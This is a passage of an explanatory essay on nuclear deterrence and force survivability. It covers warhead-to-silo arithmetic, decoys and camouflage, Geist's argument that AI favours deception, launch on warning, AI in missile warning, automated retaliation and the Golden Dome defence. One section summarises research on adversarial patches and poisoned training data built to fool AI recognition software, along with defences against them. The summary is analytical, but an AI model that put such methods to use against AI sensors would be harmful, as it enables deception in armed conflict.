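The number of warheads needed for a disarming strike grows faster than the number of silos. Evans and Schwalbe (2018) calculated how many warheads an attacker would need to leave no more than 20 silos intact, if each warhead had a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. The number rises almost 17-fold, from about 150 to nearly 2,500, as the defender goes from 100 silos to 800. The attacker can leave one in five silos intact when there are 100, but only one in 40 when there are 800, so it has to fire at most of the 800 three times. More accurate warheads would lower the total, but even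 at 90 percent, destroying all but 20 of 800 silos would take about 1,470 warheads, more than four-fifths of all those the United States has deployed.

Adding warheads to existing missiles is usually quicker than digging silos, but it protects much less. Suppose a state has 100 silos and its rival has 200, with one single-warhead missile in each, and each warhead has an 84 percent chance of destroying a silo. The state wants 300 warheads. The table shows what would be left after either side struck first with everything it had:

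| The state's choice | Its own warheads left if the rival strikes first | The rival's silos left if the state strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 100 missiles with one warhead each | 2 | 116 |
| Put three warheads on each missile | 7 | 18 |
| Build 200 more silos for single-warhead missiles | 131 | 18 |
| Build the same silos, but give all its warheads a CEP of 400 m | 131 | 159 |

Putting three warheads on each missile frightens the rival without making the state much safer. The rival can destroy three warheads by hitting one silo, so the state has a strong reason to fire early in a crisis. New silos protect the state far better, but the rival faces the same 300 accurate warheads. Only the last choice, using inaccurate warheads, protects the state and leaves the rival fairly secure, because such warheads can destroy cities but not many silos. Few armed forces would choose worse guidance,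 however, and a rival could hardly check the warheads' accuracy from outside.

The choice is different for submarines, because extra warheads on a boat at sea would probably survive along with the boat. NIPP (2025) recommends loading more warheads onto existing American missiles, which could raise the deployed total from about 1,660 to roughly 2,200. It says the submarine missiles could be loaded within months. It argues that the United States probably cannot threaten all the new targets China has created by expanding its nuclear forces and building underground facilities. But the added warheads would be accurate enough to threaten Chinese silos, which would give China a reason to expand its arsenal further or dig more underground facilities.

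In *China and Nuclear Weapons*, Talmadge (2019) described an earlier stage of the same problem. China's improvements to its small arsenal seemed largely meant to help it survive, but they caused anxiety in Washington. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) had warned that American weapons and defences might push China to enlarge its force or adopt launch on warning.

Arms reductions can go wrong for a related reason. Lieber and Press point out in the Belfer Center brief that a treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons leaves an attacker with fewer targets, while conventional weapons and submarine-hunting forces keep improving. This is a good argument against removing silos, launchers or submarines, but a much weaker one against removing warheads from missiles that carry several. In the example above, if the state went from three warheads per missile back to one, it would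 have about five fewer surviving warheads, and its rival would have almost 100 more surviving silos.

A country that insists on being able to destroy every enemy silo will need more warheads each time its enemy builds more silos. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, warn that this could lead to a three-way arms race between the United States, Russia and China. To avoid one, they suggest that the United States reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting civilians. A force meant only to threaten cities could stay much smaller, because the number of large cities does not rise when a rival builds silos. But the United States would then have to plan openly to kill city residents.

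## How do states hide weapons and deceive AI sensors?

A state that cannot afford hundreds of new silos can try to stop an attacker from knowing where to aim. Armies have long done this with nets, tunnels and dummy vehicles. Now that software does much of the searching, they have to mislead computers as well as human analysts. Each method affects the attacker's picture in its own way:

| Method | Effect on an observer | What can give it away |
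|---|---|---|
| Movement | The last known position goes out of date | Moving vehicles stand out on some radars |
| Tunnels and shelters | Only the entrance is visible | Digging, and traffic at the entrance |
| Camouflage | The weapon blends into its surroundings | A type of sensor that the crew forgot |
| Radio silence | There are no transmissions to locate | Crews who break it |
| Decoys | There are too many possible targets | Missing heat, wheel tracks or crews |
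| False signals | A unit seems to be somewhere else, or in several places | Cameras that show nothing there |
| False data | The observer's own files or training pictures are wrong | Comparison with trusted records |

Camouflage has to work against several sensors at once. Paint and netting can hide a launcher from an ordinary camera, but its engine stays warm after it stops, so an infrared camera may still detect it unless the crew covers it with insulation. Metal edges and corners show up on radar, so hiding them requires netting that absorbs or scatters radio waves. A decoy has to reproduce these signals, so a wooden launcher needs a heater and some metal to keep it from looking cold in infrared and faint on radar.

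Generative AI makes false signals cheaper to produce. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes its use to fake voices and messages, as well as radar, heat and sound signatures meant for other machines to read.

### Twenty launchers and 180 decoys

Suppose a state scatters 20 launchers among 180 good decoys. An attacker who cannot tell them apart must give each object a 10 percent chance of being real. Now suppose an infrared sensor detects engine heat from 80 percent of the launchers and 20 percent of the decoys. Heat is then four times likelier to come from a launcher than from a decoy, so

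odds that a warm object is real = (20 ÷ 180) × 4 = 4 to 9, or about 31%

The sensor would flag 16 launchers and 36 decoys. If the attacker fired only at those 52 objects, it would waste about two weapons in three and still miss four launchers. To be sure of hitting every launcher, it would have to attack all 200 objects, or ten for each launcher.

The state could make the sensor less useful by putting heaters in more of the decoys. If half of them looked warm, a warm object would have only a 15 percent chance of being real. Or it could insulate the launchers until they looked warm no more often than the decoys, and the chance would fall back to 10 percent. Insulation might be cheaper, because there are only 20 launchers.

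Decoys also need a lot of room. A nuclear warhead can miss a launcher by almost three kilometres and still destroy it, so a decoy parked beside one doesn't protect it. The 200 objects would have to be almost six kilometres apart, spread over more than 5,000 square kilometres. China has plenty of space, but it would also need crews to move and maintain the decoys.

### Why Edward Geist expects deception to gain more than detection

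Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will help those who hide more than those who search. American commanders have often predicted the opposite. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force expected that early in the next century it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. New computers and networks have repeatedly fallen short of such predictions, and Geist does not attribute this to immature technology. Lin (2025) explains his two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

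The data may be false because an enemy agent planted a report or a sensor is faulty. To combine many reports, software needs a theory of which ones to trust, and it cannot simply learn that theory from the same doubtful reports. If the theory is wrong, collecting more data may not help.

The other reason is the amount of computation. If two radar sweeps each show 20 moving vehicles, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways for an attacker to match the vehicles in one sweep to those in the other. Known methods can find the best match without trying them all, but for three or more sweeps, no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the numbers grow. Extra sensors rule out some false pictures of the battlefield, but they also add to the combinations the software must consider. Geist argues that the work grows faster than the available computing power.

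Lin points out that this result holds for the worst cases, which may seldom arise. A launcher cannot travel 100 kilometres in ten minutes, for example, so software can discard most pairings immediately. Approximate answers also take far less computing. They may be good enough for a commander who wants to hit most of an enemy's tanks, but they are much less useful to an attacker who must destroy nearly every nuclear launcher. The danger of false data seems the stronger of Geist's reasons, because faster computers do not reduce it.

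Geist also expects states to automate deception. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) uses the term "fog of war machines" for software that plans deceptions to make an opponent's information less reliable. One technique pairs a program that produces fakes with another that tries to spot them, and each improves by learning from the other. The technique has produced convincing photographs of people who do not exist, and Geist and Blumenthal think it could also produce fake sensor signatures of important military targets.

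Fakes need not look like anything in particular. Geist and Blumenthal reproduce a computer-generated picture that resembles a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. An army might create the same effect by arranging decoys, fake radio traffic and real equipment so that neither software nor analysts could make sense of the scene. It could also mix fake signals into its genuine radio traffic, which would deprive the opponent of reliable examples to learn from.

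Insight Turkey's review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, lists other parts of such a machine, including faked radio intercepts and physical objects designed to trick recognition software. Geist calls the intended effect "engineered multistability", in which each sensor reading would fit several contradictory explanations and the observer could not quickly confirm or rule out any of them.

Geist thinks the hider will gain more than the attacker because it knows its own forces. It can simulate the attacker's sensors and test countermeasures against them, while the attacker must plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet. A state can also study a method that might find its submarines and learn how to defeat it. Geist therefore expects states to "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness". Lin adds that hiders have adapted before. When radar exposed bombers,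 for example, their crews flew low, jammed the radar and dropped chaff, strips of material that create false echoes.

This argument is persuasive for a state with good engineers and detailed knowledge of its rival's sensors, but less so for a poorer state. A review in Insight Turkey criticises the book for its limited coverage of regions such as South Asia, and Bracken judged in 2020 that Pakistan and North Korea had been slow to recognise how seriously improved tracking threatened their forces.

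### Patterns that fool image recognition

A state can also attack the recognition software directly. Researchers have designed printed patterns, called adversarial patches, that make the software less confident that a picture contains a vehicle, though a person would still see it.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches against an older program that finds cars in aerial photographs. Pasting the patches into the pictures digitally cut the program's accuracy score from 56 percent to between 6 and 11 percent. But a random pattern of the same size on the car's roof cut the score to 20 percent, so most of the drop came from simply covering the roof. Woo and Lee then printed the patches and filmed real cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. With a patch on the roof, the program's confidence averaged between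 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. They had complete access to the program while designing the patches, which a state trying to fool a rival's secret software would not have.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, made their test more realistic by using patches that fitted on a flat panel, used only colours a particular printer could reproduce, and allowed for the blurring of fine detail at altitude. In simulation, the patches succeeded about 12 percent of the time. A physical test found no effect, but it could only rule out success rates above about 13 percent, so the patches may still work as well as they did in simulation.

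The trick would be harder to use against satellites. In the images that Shrestha and colleagues used, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a two-metre patch was about 36 pixels wide. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, it would be about seven pixels wide, too few for a detailed pattern. A missile launcher has room for a larger patch, but an analyst might notice it, and a printed patch would not hide the vehicle from radar. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates placing metal reflectors on and around a tank so that recognition software misreads its radar image from many angles.

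Defences are improving too. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained a car detector on pictures with the background blacked out and random patches on the cars, which taught it to rely on more of the car's features. On a scale from 0 to 1, its confidence under attack was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and tests with printed patches confirmed the improvement. The method worked with fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures, which matters because pictures of real launchers are scarce. But Wang and colleagues note that attackers have broken some earlier defences by designing patches specifically against them, and *IPG* (2025) says that a comprehensive defence "remains an elusive goal".

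Patches look like a poor way to protect a nuclear force. A state would have to guess which software its rival used, and a single update to that software could make the patches useless without the state knowing.

### Decoys in Kosovo, Ukraine and Iran

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its campaign against the Albanians of Kosovo. RAND's *Disjointed War* and Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, give strikingly different counts of the armour that NATO hit:

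| Who counted | Tanks, with self-propelled guns in the first three rows |
|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93, of which 26 were destroyed |
| *Newsweek*, using data from a NATO inspection team | 14 |
| Serbian commander, after the withdrawal | 13 |
| Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations | 9 fewer in 2000 than in 1999 |

Reporters gave decoys much of the credit for protecting Yugoslav forces in Kosovo. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* described fake guns and painted roads, and its correspondent toured 400 miles without finding anything to contradict a Serbian general's claim that his army had lost only seven tanks. But *Disjointed War* mentions only "some strikes on decoys" and emphasizes other causes much more. Cloud covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time. Yugoslav troops hid under trees and in villages, and they often moved before the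 aircraft could attack.

Phil Haun flew 28 missions over Kosovo, searching for targets with binoculars from more than 10,000 feet, and saw the number of decoys grow as the war went on. In 2010 he returned to six of the places he had attacked. Witnesses confirmed the strikes on vehicles he had seen, but not his attack on a barn where he had inferred from muddy tracks that the Serbs were hiding tanks. By 2004, in Afghanistan, his aircraft's camera was so good that he could often tell men from women by their walk. Kosovo therefore shows how well simple concealment worked against the sensors of 1999, but it is weak evidence of how well it would work against today's.

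Haun also argues that counting tanks was the wrong measure, because a hidden tank is not fighting. That is a real drawback of concealment in a conventional war, but it matters much less for a nuclear launcher, which can stay hidden for weeks and still deter an attack, as long as it can come out and fire.

The evidence from Ukraine is more recent, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the story. In 2022 an anonymous Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher within weeks, according to The Kyiv Independent (2022), citing the *Washington Post*. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* recounts that by mid-2022 Russia claimed to have destroyed 44 HIMARS launchers, when Ukraine had received only 16. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in the Press Herald,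 thought Russian forces might be overstating their successes after hitting decoys. They may also have invented kills or misjudged near misses, so we can't tell from the gap how many decoys worked.

Ukraine's decoys of Patriot air defence systems show that a good deception needs more than a model. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes copies made of painted wood, metal and broken equipment. Soldiers stay nearby to move the fake radar and launchers, and after a strike they tend to the wreckage as though it were real. The genuine units limit their radio and radar emissions so that these do not set them apart from the fakes. Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and perhaps five more later that year. Ukraine had received seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots.

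These decoys do not have to pass close inspection. Jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap drones with blurry video, and a decoy that fools one of these drones for an hour gives the real unit time to move. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* adds that a drone operator who correctly suspects a decoy still has to deal with uncertainty about whether the target is real.

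Attackers also use decoys, which can lead defenders to waste ammunition on harmless targets. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, and about 40 percent of them were decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026).

There is only weak evidence that Iran's decoys worked. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, claimed in *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) that footage of American strikes showed attacks on decoys, empty crates and abandoned boats, but it had every reason to belittle the strikes. There is stronger evidence that the United States used decoys. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that wreckage in Iran came from an ADM-160, a small missile that imitates an aircraft on radar. An air defence crew that switches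 on its radar to engage such a decoy reveals its position. An attacker could use the same trick to clear a path for drones that hunt missile launchers.

### Several sensors, careless crews and spies

Bracken's case for combining many sensors is the most serious challenge to Geist. In the example of 20 launchers and 180 decoys, suppose the attacker looks for other clues besides heat, such as radar shape, wheel tracks and radio signals. Each appears on 80 percent of the launchers and 20 percent of the decoys, independently of the others. If every weapon destroys its target, the results are:

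| Objects the attacker hits | Number hit | Launchers missed on average | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| Those that show the only clue | 52 | 4 | 1% |
| Those that show at least one of two clues | 84 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Those that show at least two of four clues | 52 | 0.5 | 58% |

With four mediocre clues instead of one, the attacker fires the same number of weapons but misses an average of half a launcher instead of four. The attacker in the last row would still have a 42 percent chance of missing at least one launcher, before allowing for weapons that fail. But decoys lose much of their value if they differ from real launchers in several unrelated ways. The hider's best answer is to make the clues fail together, for instance by building decoys from scrapped launchers, which could have the right shape, metal and wheels.

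Crews make mistakes, and the absence of track marks often exposes decoys. A nuclear decoy may have to pass as real in satellite images for years, whereas a Patriot decoy may have to pass in drone footage for only an hour. Over those years, software that stores every image could detect that a vehicle never leaves ruts after rain. The state hiding its weapons can reduce this risk by driving the decoys around and replacing them, but that is expensive.

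Spies could defeat even perfect decoys. Bracken warns of insiders, turncoats and hackers, who could reveal which vehicles were real or sabotage them. A fog-of-war machine might increase this danger. To plan a good deception, it would need the locations of the real launchers, so anyone who copied its files would have them too. It would be safer if only the crews knew the launchers' exact positions, but the machine would then be less able to coordinate the decoys around them.

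The hider also struggles to tell whether its deception is working. During the Second World War, Britain could read many German messages and learn whether Germany believed the false stories Britain had planted. Today much of the search takes place out of sight, inside algorithms and data centres. Geist's hider can test its decoys against a simulated attacker, but the simulation may rest on a poor guess about the attacker's software. Geist and Blumenthal quote Bracken's remark that deception "is hard to prove".

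An attacker would be just as unsure whether it had seen through the deception. That helps deterrence by adding to what Wu calls first strike uncertainty, but it does not reassure the hiding state, which may worry that its rival has secretly found a way around the deception.

### When does deception make a crisis safer?

Decoys help deter a nuclear attack by making a rival doubt that it has found every launcher, but they are dangerous if they convince it that it has. Ukraine benefits when Russia wrongly thinks it has destroyed a Patriot. But a nuclear power that wrongly thought it had found all of a rival's launchers might attack, and the launchers it had missed could then destroy its cities. A state that hides its missiles should therefore want its rivals to know that it uses decoys, but not which vehicles are decoys. If it kept the use of decoys secret, it would repeat the mistake the Soviet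 Union made by keeping Perimeter secret.

Even decoys that a rival knows about can mislead it about intentions. Dispersing launchers in a crisis can already look like preparation for an attack, and 180 decoys could make a move to protect 20 missiles look ten times as large. Fake radio traffic meant to conceal those missiles could sound like orders to fire them. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites Geist's hopeful view that AI-assisted deception could help deterrence hold. But she warns that opacity, which she links closely to deception, makes it harder to judge a rival's capabilities and intentions.

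Geist and Blumenthal expect "a more jittery world" for much the same reason. States that know they are missing something will feel insecure and stay on alert longer, which tires their forces. Sincere attempts at openness may also fail, because each side can suspect the other of staging them.

Deception about peaceful intentions may do the most lasting damage. According to The Week's *‘Good cop, bad cop’* (2026), an Iranian outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards alleged in June 2026 that President Donald Trump's reported decision to delay a strike was a ruse to make Iran less wary before a larger operation. Even if the allegation is false, a government that believed it would have reason to distrust the next offer to hold back, and in a nuclear crisis such an offer might be the best chance of avoiding war.

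A state could try to hide only the locations of its launchers and be truthful about how many it has and whether they are preparing to fire. In the example, it would announce that it had 20 launchers and 180 decoys. Its rivals would then have less reason to fear a secret build-up, but they would want to check the number. The tunnels and nets that protect the launchers would also make it harder for inspectors to count them.

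## What do states do when they no longer trust hiding and hardening?

A state that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them before the attack lands, or arrange for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders. Both are fairly cheap, but they make it harder to catch a mistake. The state can also build defences against incoming missiles, or new weapons that get around a rival's defences. These cost far more and can frighten the rival into expanding its own force.

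### Launching before the warheads arrive

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the United States would handle a large missile attack. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rockets. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then look for the missiles as they came over the Arctic. The military wants evidence from two kinds of sensor because whatever fools one is unlikely to fool the other.

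Officers would assess the evidence in a conference call. If they found it credible, they would hold another call with the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders. The president would choose from a set of war plans that a military aide carries in a briefcase, and prove his identity with codes on a card. The command centre would send short encrypted orders by several routes, and the missile crews would check the codes before launching. The president could still recall bombers, but nobody could stop a missile after launch.

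Hays puts the warning time at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for missiles from nearby submarines. If confirming the attack took five minutes, and sending the order and launching took another five, a 30-minute warning would leave leaders 20 minutes to decide and a 15-minute warning five. A submarine's missile that would arrive in ten minutes would leave them no time to decide.

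Launch on warning protects silo missiles without making a rival's weapons more vulnerable. But a launch on a false alarm would start the war the policy is meant to deter. The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would fire on warning, after the first explosions or after the whole attack. It can wait because it usually has hundreds of warheads at sea. Waiting is riskier for a state with few submarines, such as China, which is building its own warning system.

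### How fear changes the meaning of an alarm

Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, then

chance that an alarm is real = (*p* × 0.99) ÷ (*p* × 0.99 + (1 − *p*) × 0.001)

In peacetime, *p* might be 1 in 100,000. An alarm would then mean an attack only about 1 percent of the time, and an officer who dismissed it would almost certainly be right. In a crisis, leaders might put *p* at 1 in 100. The same alarm from the same equipment would then look about 91 percent likely to be real. Extra evidence changes the results:

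| What the warning system reports | If the chance of attack is 1 in 100,000 | If it is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 1% | 91% |
| One sensor reports an attack, and its false alarms are ten times rarer | 9% | 99% |
| One sensor reports an attack, but a second detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
| Two independent sensors report an attack | 91% | over 99.9% |

The figure of 1 in 100 is only what the leaders believe. If the true chance is still 1 in 100,000, about 99 in 100 alarms are false, even though the leaders think nine in ten are real. A government that overestimates the danger of a disarming strike will therefore trust alarms it should doubt.

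The last row assumes that the two sensors never share a fault. If even one in ten false alarms appeared on both sensors, an attack reported by both in peacetime would be real only about 9 percent of the time, instead of 91 percent. Such shared faults can arise in the computers that process the data. In 1979 a training tape caused a false warning at the American air defence headquarters. Officers held a conference to assess the threat, but did not call the next conference, which would have prepared a response.

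### AI in the warning system

Warning systems have used automation since the 1950s, when computers began to process radar data on Soviet bombers. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could extend this automation. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect a malfunctioning sensor. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

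If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the system in the example would produce one about every 27 years instead of every 2.7 years. That would make everyone safer, including the rival. Hays also hopes clearer data would leave time for longer discussions among more people. But a government would have to choose to use the time that way, and a rival's faster missiles could eliminate the extra time.

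Combining the data creates a new risk, because if one program interprets every sensor, a single error could make independent sensors seem to agree. Hays asks how officers should weigh reports from newer satellites that have not passed the strict checks required for nuclear warning. An enemy could also tamper with the data used to train the software. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train it on data from missile tests and simulations.

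People may also stop questioning a system that is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias. If false alarms occurred only once in 27 years, most officers would never have seen one. Agahi warns against acting on poorly checked AI assessments and cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. The US military was using AI to help identify targets in that war. The strike's planners probably had more time to check their information than a president would have during an attack, although the strike is not evidence about missile warning.

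AI seems safest when it looks for broken sensors and most dangerous when it estimates whether a rival is about to attack. Agahi points out that software may detect a launch correctly without understanding the political situation. In the example, an error in the estimate of *p* can outweigh the benefit of a large improvement in the sensors. The KGB used a computer model in the 1980s to try to produce a similar estimate.

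### Retaliation without the leaders

A state can also let officers retaliate if its leaders are dead or out of contact. Hays describes an American command aircraft that carries a general or admiral who can direct nuclear operations if the command centres on the ground are lost. Its crew can launch land-based missiles by radio. This makes killing the president less useful to an attacker, but more people could then order a launch by mistake or without permission. The rules for handing over this authority are secret.

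Full automation would go further than the Soviet Perimeter system, which still relied on a crew in a bunker. In 2019 the American scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own "dead hand" because fast, stealthy weapons were leaving less time to respond. In reply, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) cited Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College, one of whose main objections was the risk of an accidental launch.

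Letting algorithms decide whether to retaliate may appeal more under pressure. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that in many war games run by the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider, players wanted this when they feared losing all contact with their forces. They seldom explained how such a system would work, or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended. The games are weaker evidence of what governments would do than of what frightened people might ask for.

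The risk of starting a war by mistake depends on what triggers the system. Perimeter was meant to wait for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, which are much harder to detect falsely than a missile launch. A system that fired whenever the single sensor in the example reported an attack would, on average, start a nuclear war by mistake within three years.

### Could automation make nuclear threats more effective?

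Automation could also serve an aggressor. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. The paper argues that a leader could similarly give a computer control of the launch, since the computer would not factor in the damage from a nuclear war unless someone had programmed it to.

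Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in Britain with an imaginary crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other AI launches the weapon automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

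| Who took part | Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: strong opposition to a NATO attack was 20%, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No: about 39% in both versions | Yes: support for a NATO attack was about nine points lower |

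Participants in the first study were told explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies because it might have exaggerated the effect. They had also expected automation to increase support for military spending, but the first study found no increase. Between 42 and 47 percent of its participants still supported a NATO attack.

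The politicians' answers only partly fit the theory. They were more willing to back down when a computer was in charge, but they did not think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates in that case, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Each politician also read both versions, which could have encouraged them to give different answers, although Schwartz and Horowitz defend this design as a valid way to study a small group.

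A bigger objection is that real governments could not be sure the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that a state would be unlikely to show its enemies the source code, and that it might falsely claim the system was on to gain the advantage without the danger. They reply that reasonable suspicion could be enough to make a rival cautious. A desperate military situation might add to that suspicion, as might public statements that put a leader's reputation at stake.

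This is modest evidence that automation could help a nuclear threat succeed, and a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a real crisis. But leaders who were losing a war might still think automation was worth trying. Schwartz and Horowitz also expect automation to appeal to states that fear losing their leaders in a first strike. Rivals would struggle to tell whether such a system was only for retaliation, since a government could later change the conditions for firing.

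### What have governments said about human control?

According to *Delegating Destruction*, the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Washington and Beijing have also agreed informally not to automate nuclear decisions. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania research centre that Horowitz directs, says governments have found it easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have made no formal commitments to renounce them.

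The United States has gone into more detail. In its defence law for 2025, Congress said that AI should not weaken the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that a human would remain "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing the president's decision. The word "informing" matters because, if the promise covered only launches, software could still determine which warnings the president saw.

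The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account. Hays adds that human oversight often fails under time pressure. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with a highly automated air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner even though its crew controlled the weapon throughout.

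### Why a shield can look like part of an attack

The owner of a missile defence may care mainly about surviving an attack, but a rival has to ask how many of its missiles would get through after a first strike. Suppose a defence can stop exactly ten missiles at once, and a rival has 300 missiles with one warhead each:

| | Missiles fired at the defender | Missiles stopped | Missiles that get through |
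|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | 300 | 10 (3%) | 290 |
| The defender first destroys 96% of the rival's missiles | 12 | 10 (83%) | 2 |

A defence that can stop ten missiles could lead a rival to build 250 more. If the rival wants at least ten warheads to get through, it needs 20 missiles to survive a first strike instead of ten. With only 4 percent surviving, it would have to build 500 missiles instead of 250.

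Real defences are less reliable than this, so the owner has to allow for failures, while the rival has to allow for the chance that the defence works better than expected.

The effect of interceptors also depends on what they protect. Short-range interceptors around missile silos or command bunkers would help a state retaliate but would leave its cities exposed, so its rival could still deter it. They might also reduce the pressure to launch on warning. A national defence covers the cities too, so a rival is more likely to see it as preparation for a first strike.

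### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump ordered a national missile defence on 27 January 2025 and soon named it Golden Dome. His order called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including those by "peer" powers, which in practice means Russia and China. In May 2025 he said it would cost about $175 billion and take around three years.

The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, has since described a more limited first stage. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he aims to link existing defences by 2028 to protect against attacks by small states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology, such as lasers and other directed-energy weapons.

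The most disputed part of the plan is a fleet of orbiting interceptors meant to hit missiles in space. Twelve companies passed the first ground tests in August 2026, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. The Space Force expects to pay the competing companies $3.2 billion in prizes before it decides whether to buy a full system.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system able to do roughly what Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Its design would put 7,800 interceptors in orbit but could engage only ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. So many are needed because satellites in low orbit are always moving, and most would be too far away when a missile was launched. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the thin air at that height could drag them down within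 about five years. Replacing them all at that rate would require about 1,560 new interceptors a year.

Interceptors in orbit account for about 70 percent of the roughly $1 trillion that the Congressional Budget Office expects the missile defense equipment to cost. That comes to around $70 billion for each missile the system could engage at once. Even if AI made the equipment ten times cheaper, the figure would still be about $7 billion, so a rival could probably add missiles for much less than the United States would have to spend to stop them.

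Guetlein puts the cost of his programme at $185 billion over ten years. He told Congress that outside estimates just multiply the price of old systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, also questioned CBO's assumptions, though he credited it with admitting that it did not know the real cost. But the Pentagon had refused to brief CBO on the design. Guetlein's figure and CBO's also cover different periods and probably different systems, so his lower figure does not show that the United States could afford what Trump ordered.

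Golden Dome is already short of money. In 2025 Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in space, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass a budget bill without the other party's votes. The administration requested about $17.5 billion more for Golden Dome for 2027, mostly through reconciliation, but in September 2026 the Senate's Republican leader suggested that the money was unlikely to come. Guetlein had warned that the effort would probably end if it got no more funding (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*). In November a Republican-led Senate committee cut the request sharply in a draft bill (Lawrence 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). That week the programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop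 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system* notes that CBO expects even the full system could not stop a large attack by Russia or China, so Golden Dome does not threaten either country's ability to retaliate today. But Russian and Chinese planners are choosing weapons for the 2030s and 2040s, and they have to consider what the United States might build by then and how few of their own missiles might survive a first strike to face it.

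### Russian and Chinese replies

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing". Russia's weapons programme began much earlier. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences, which the United States had been free to expand since leaving the treaty that limited them in 2002. China has tested a way to deliver a warhead from orbit. Each weapon has a different way past the defences:

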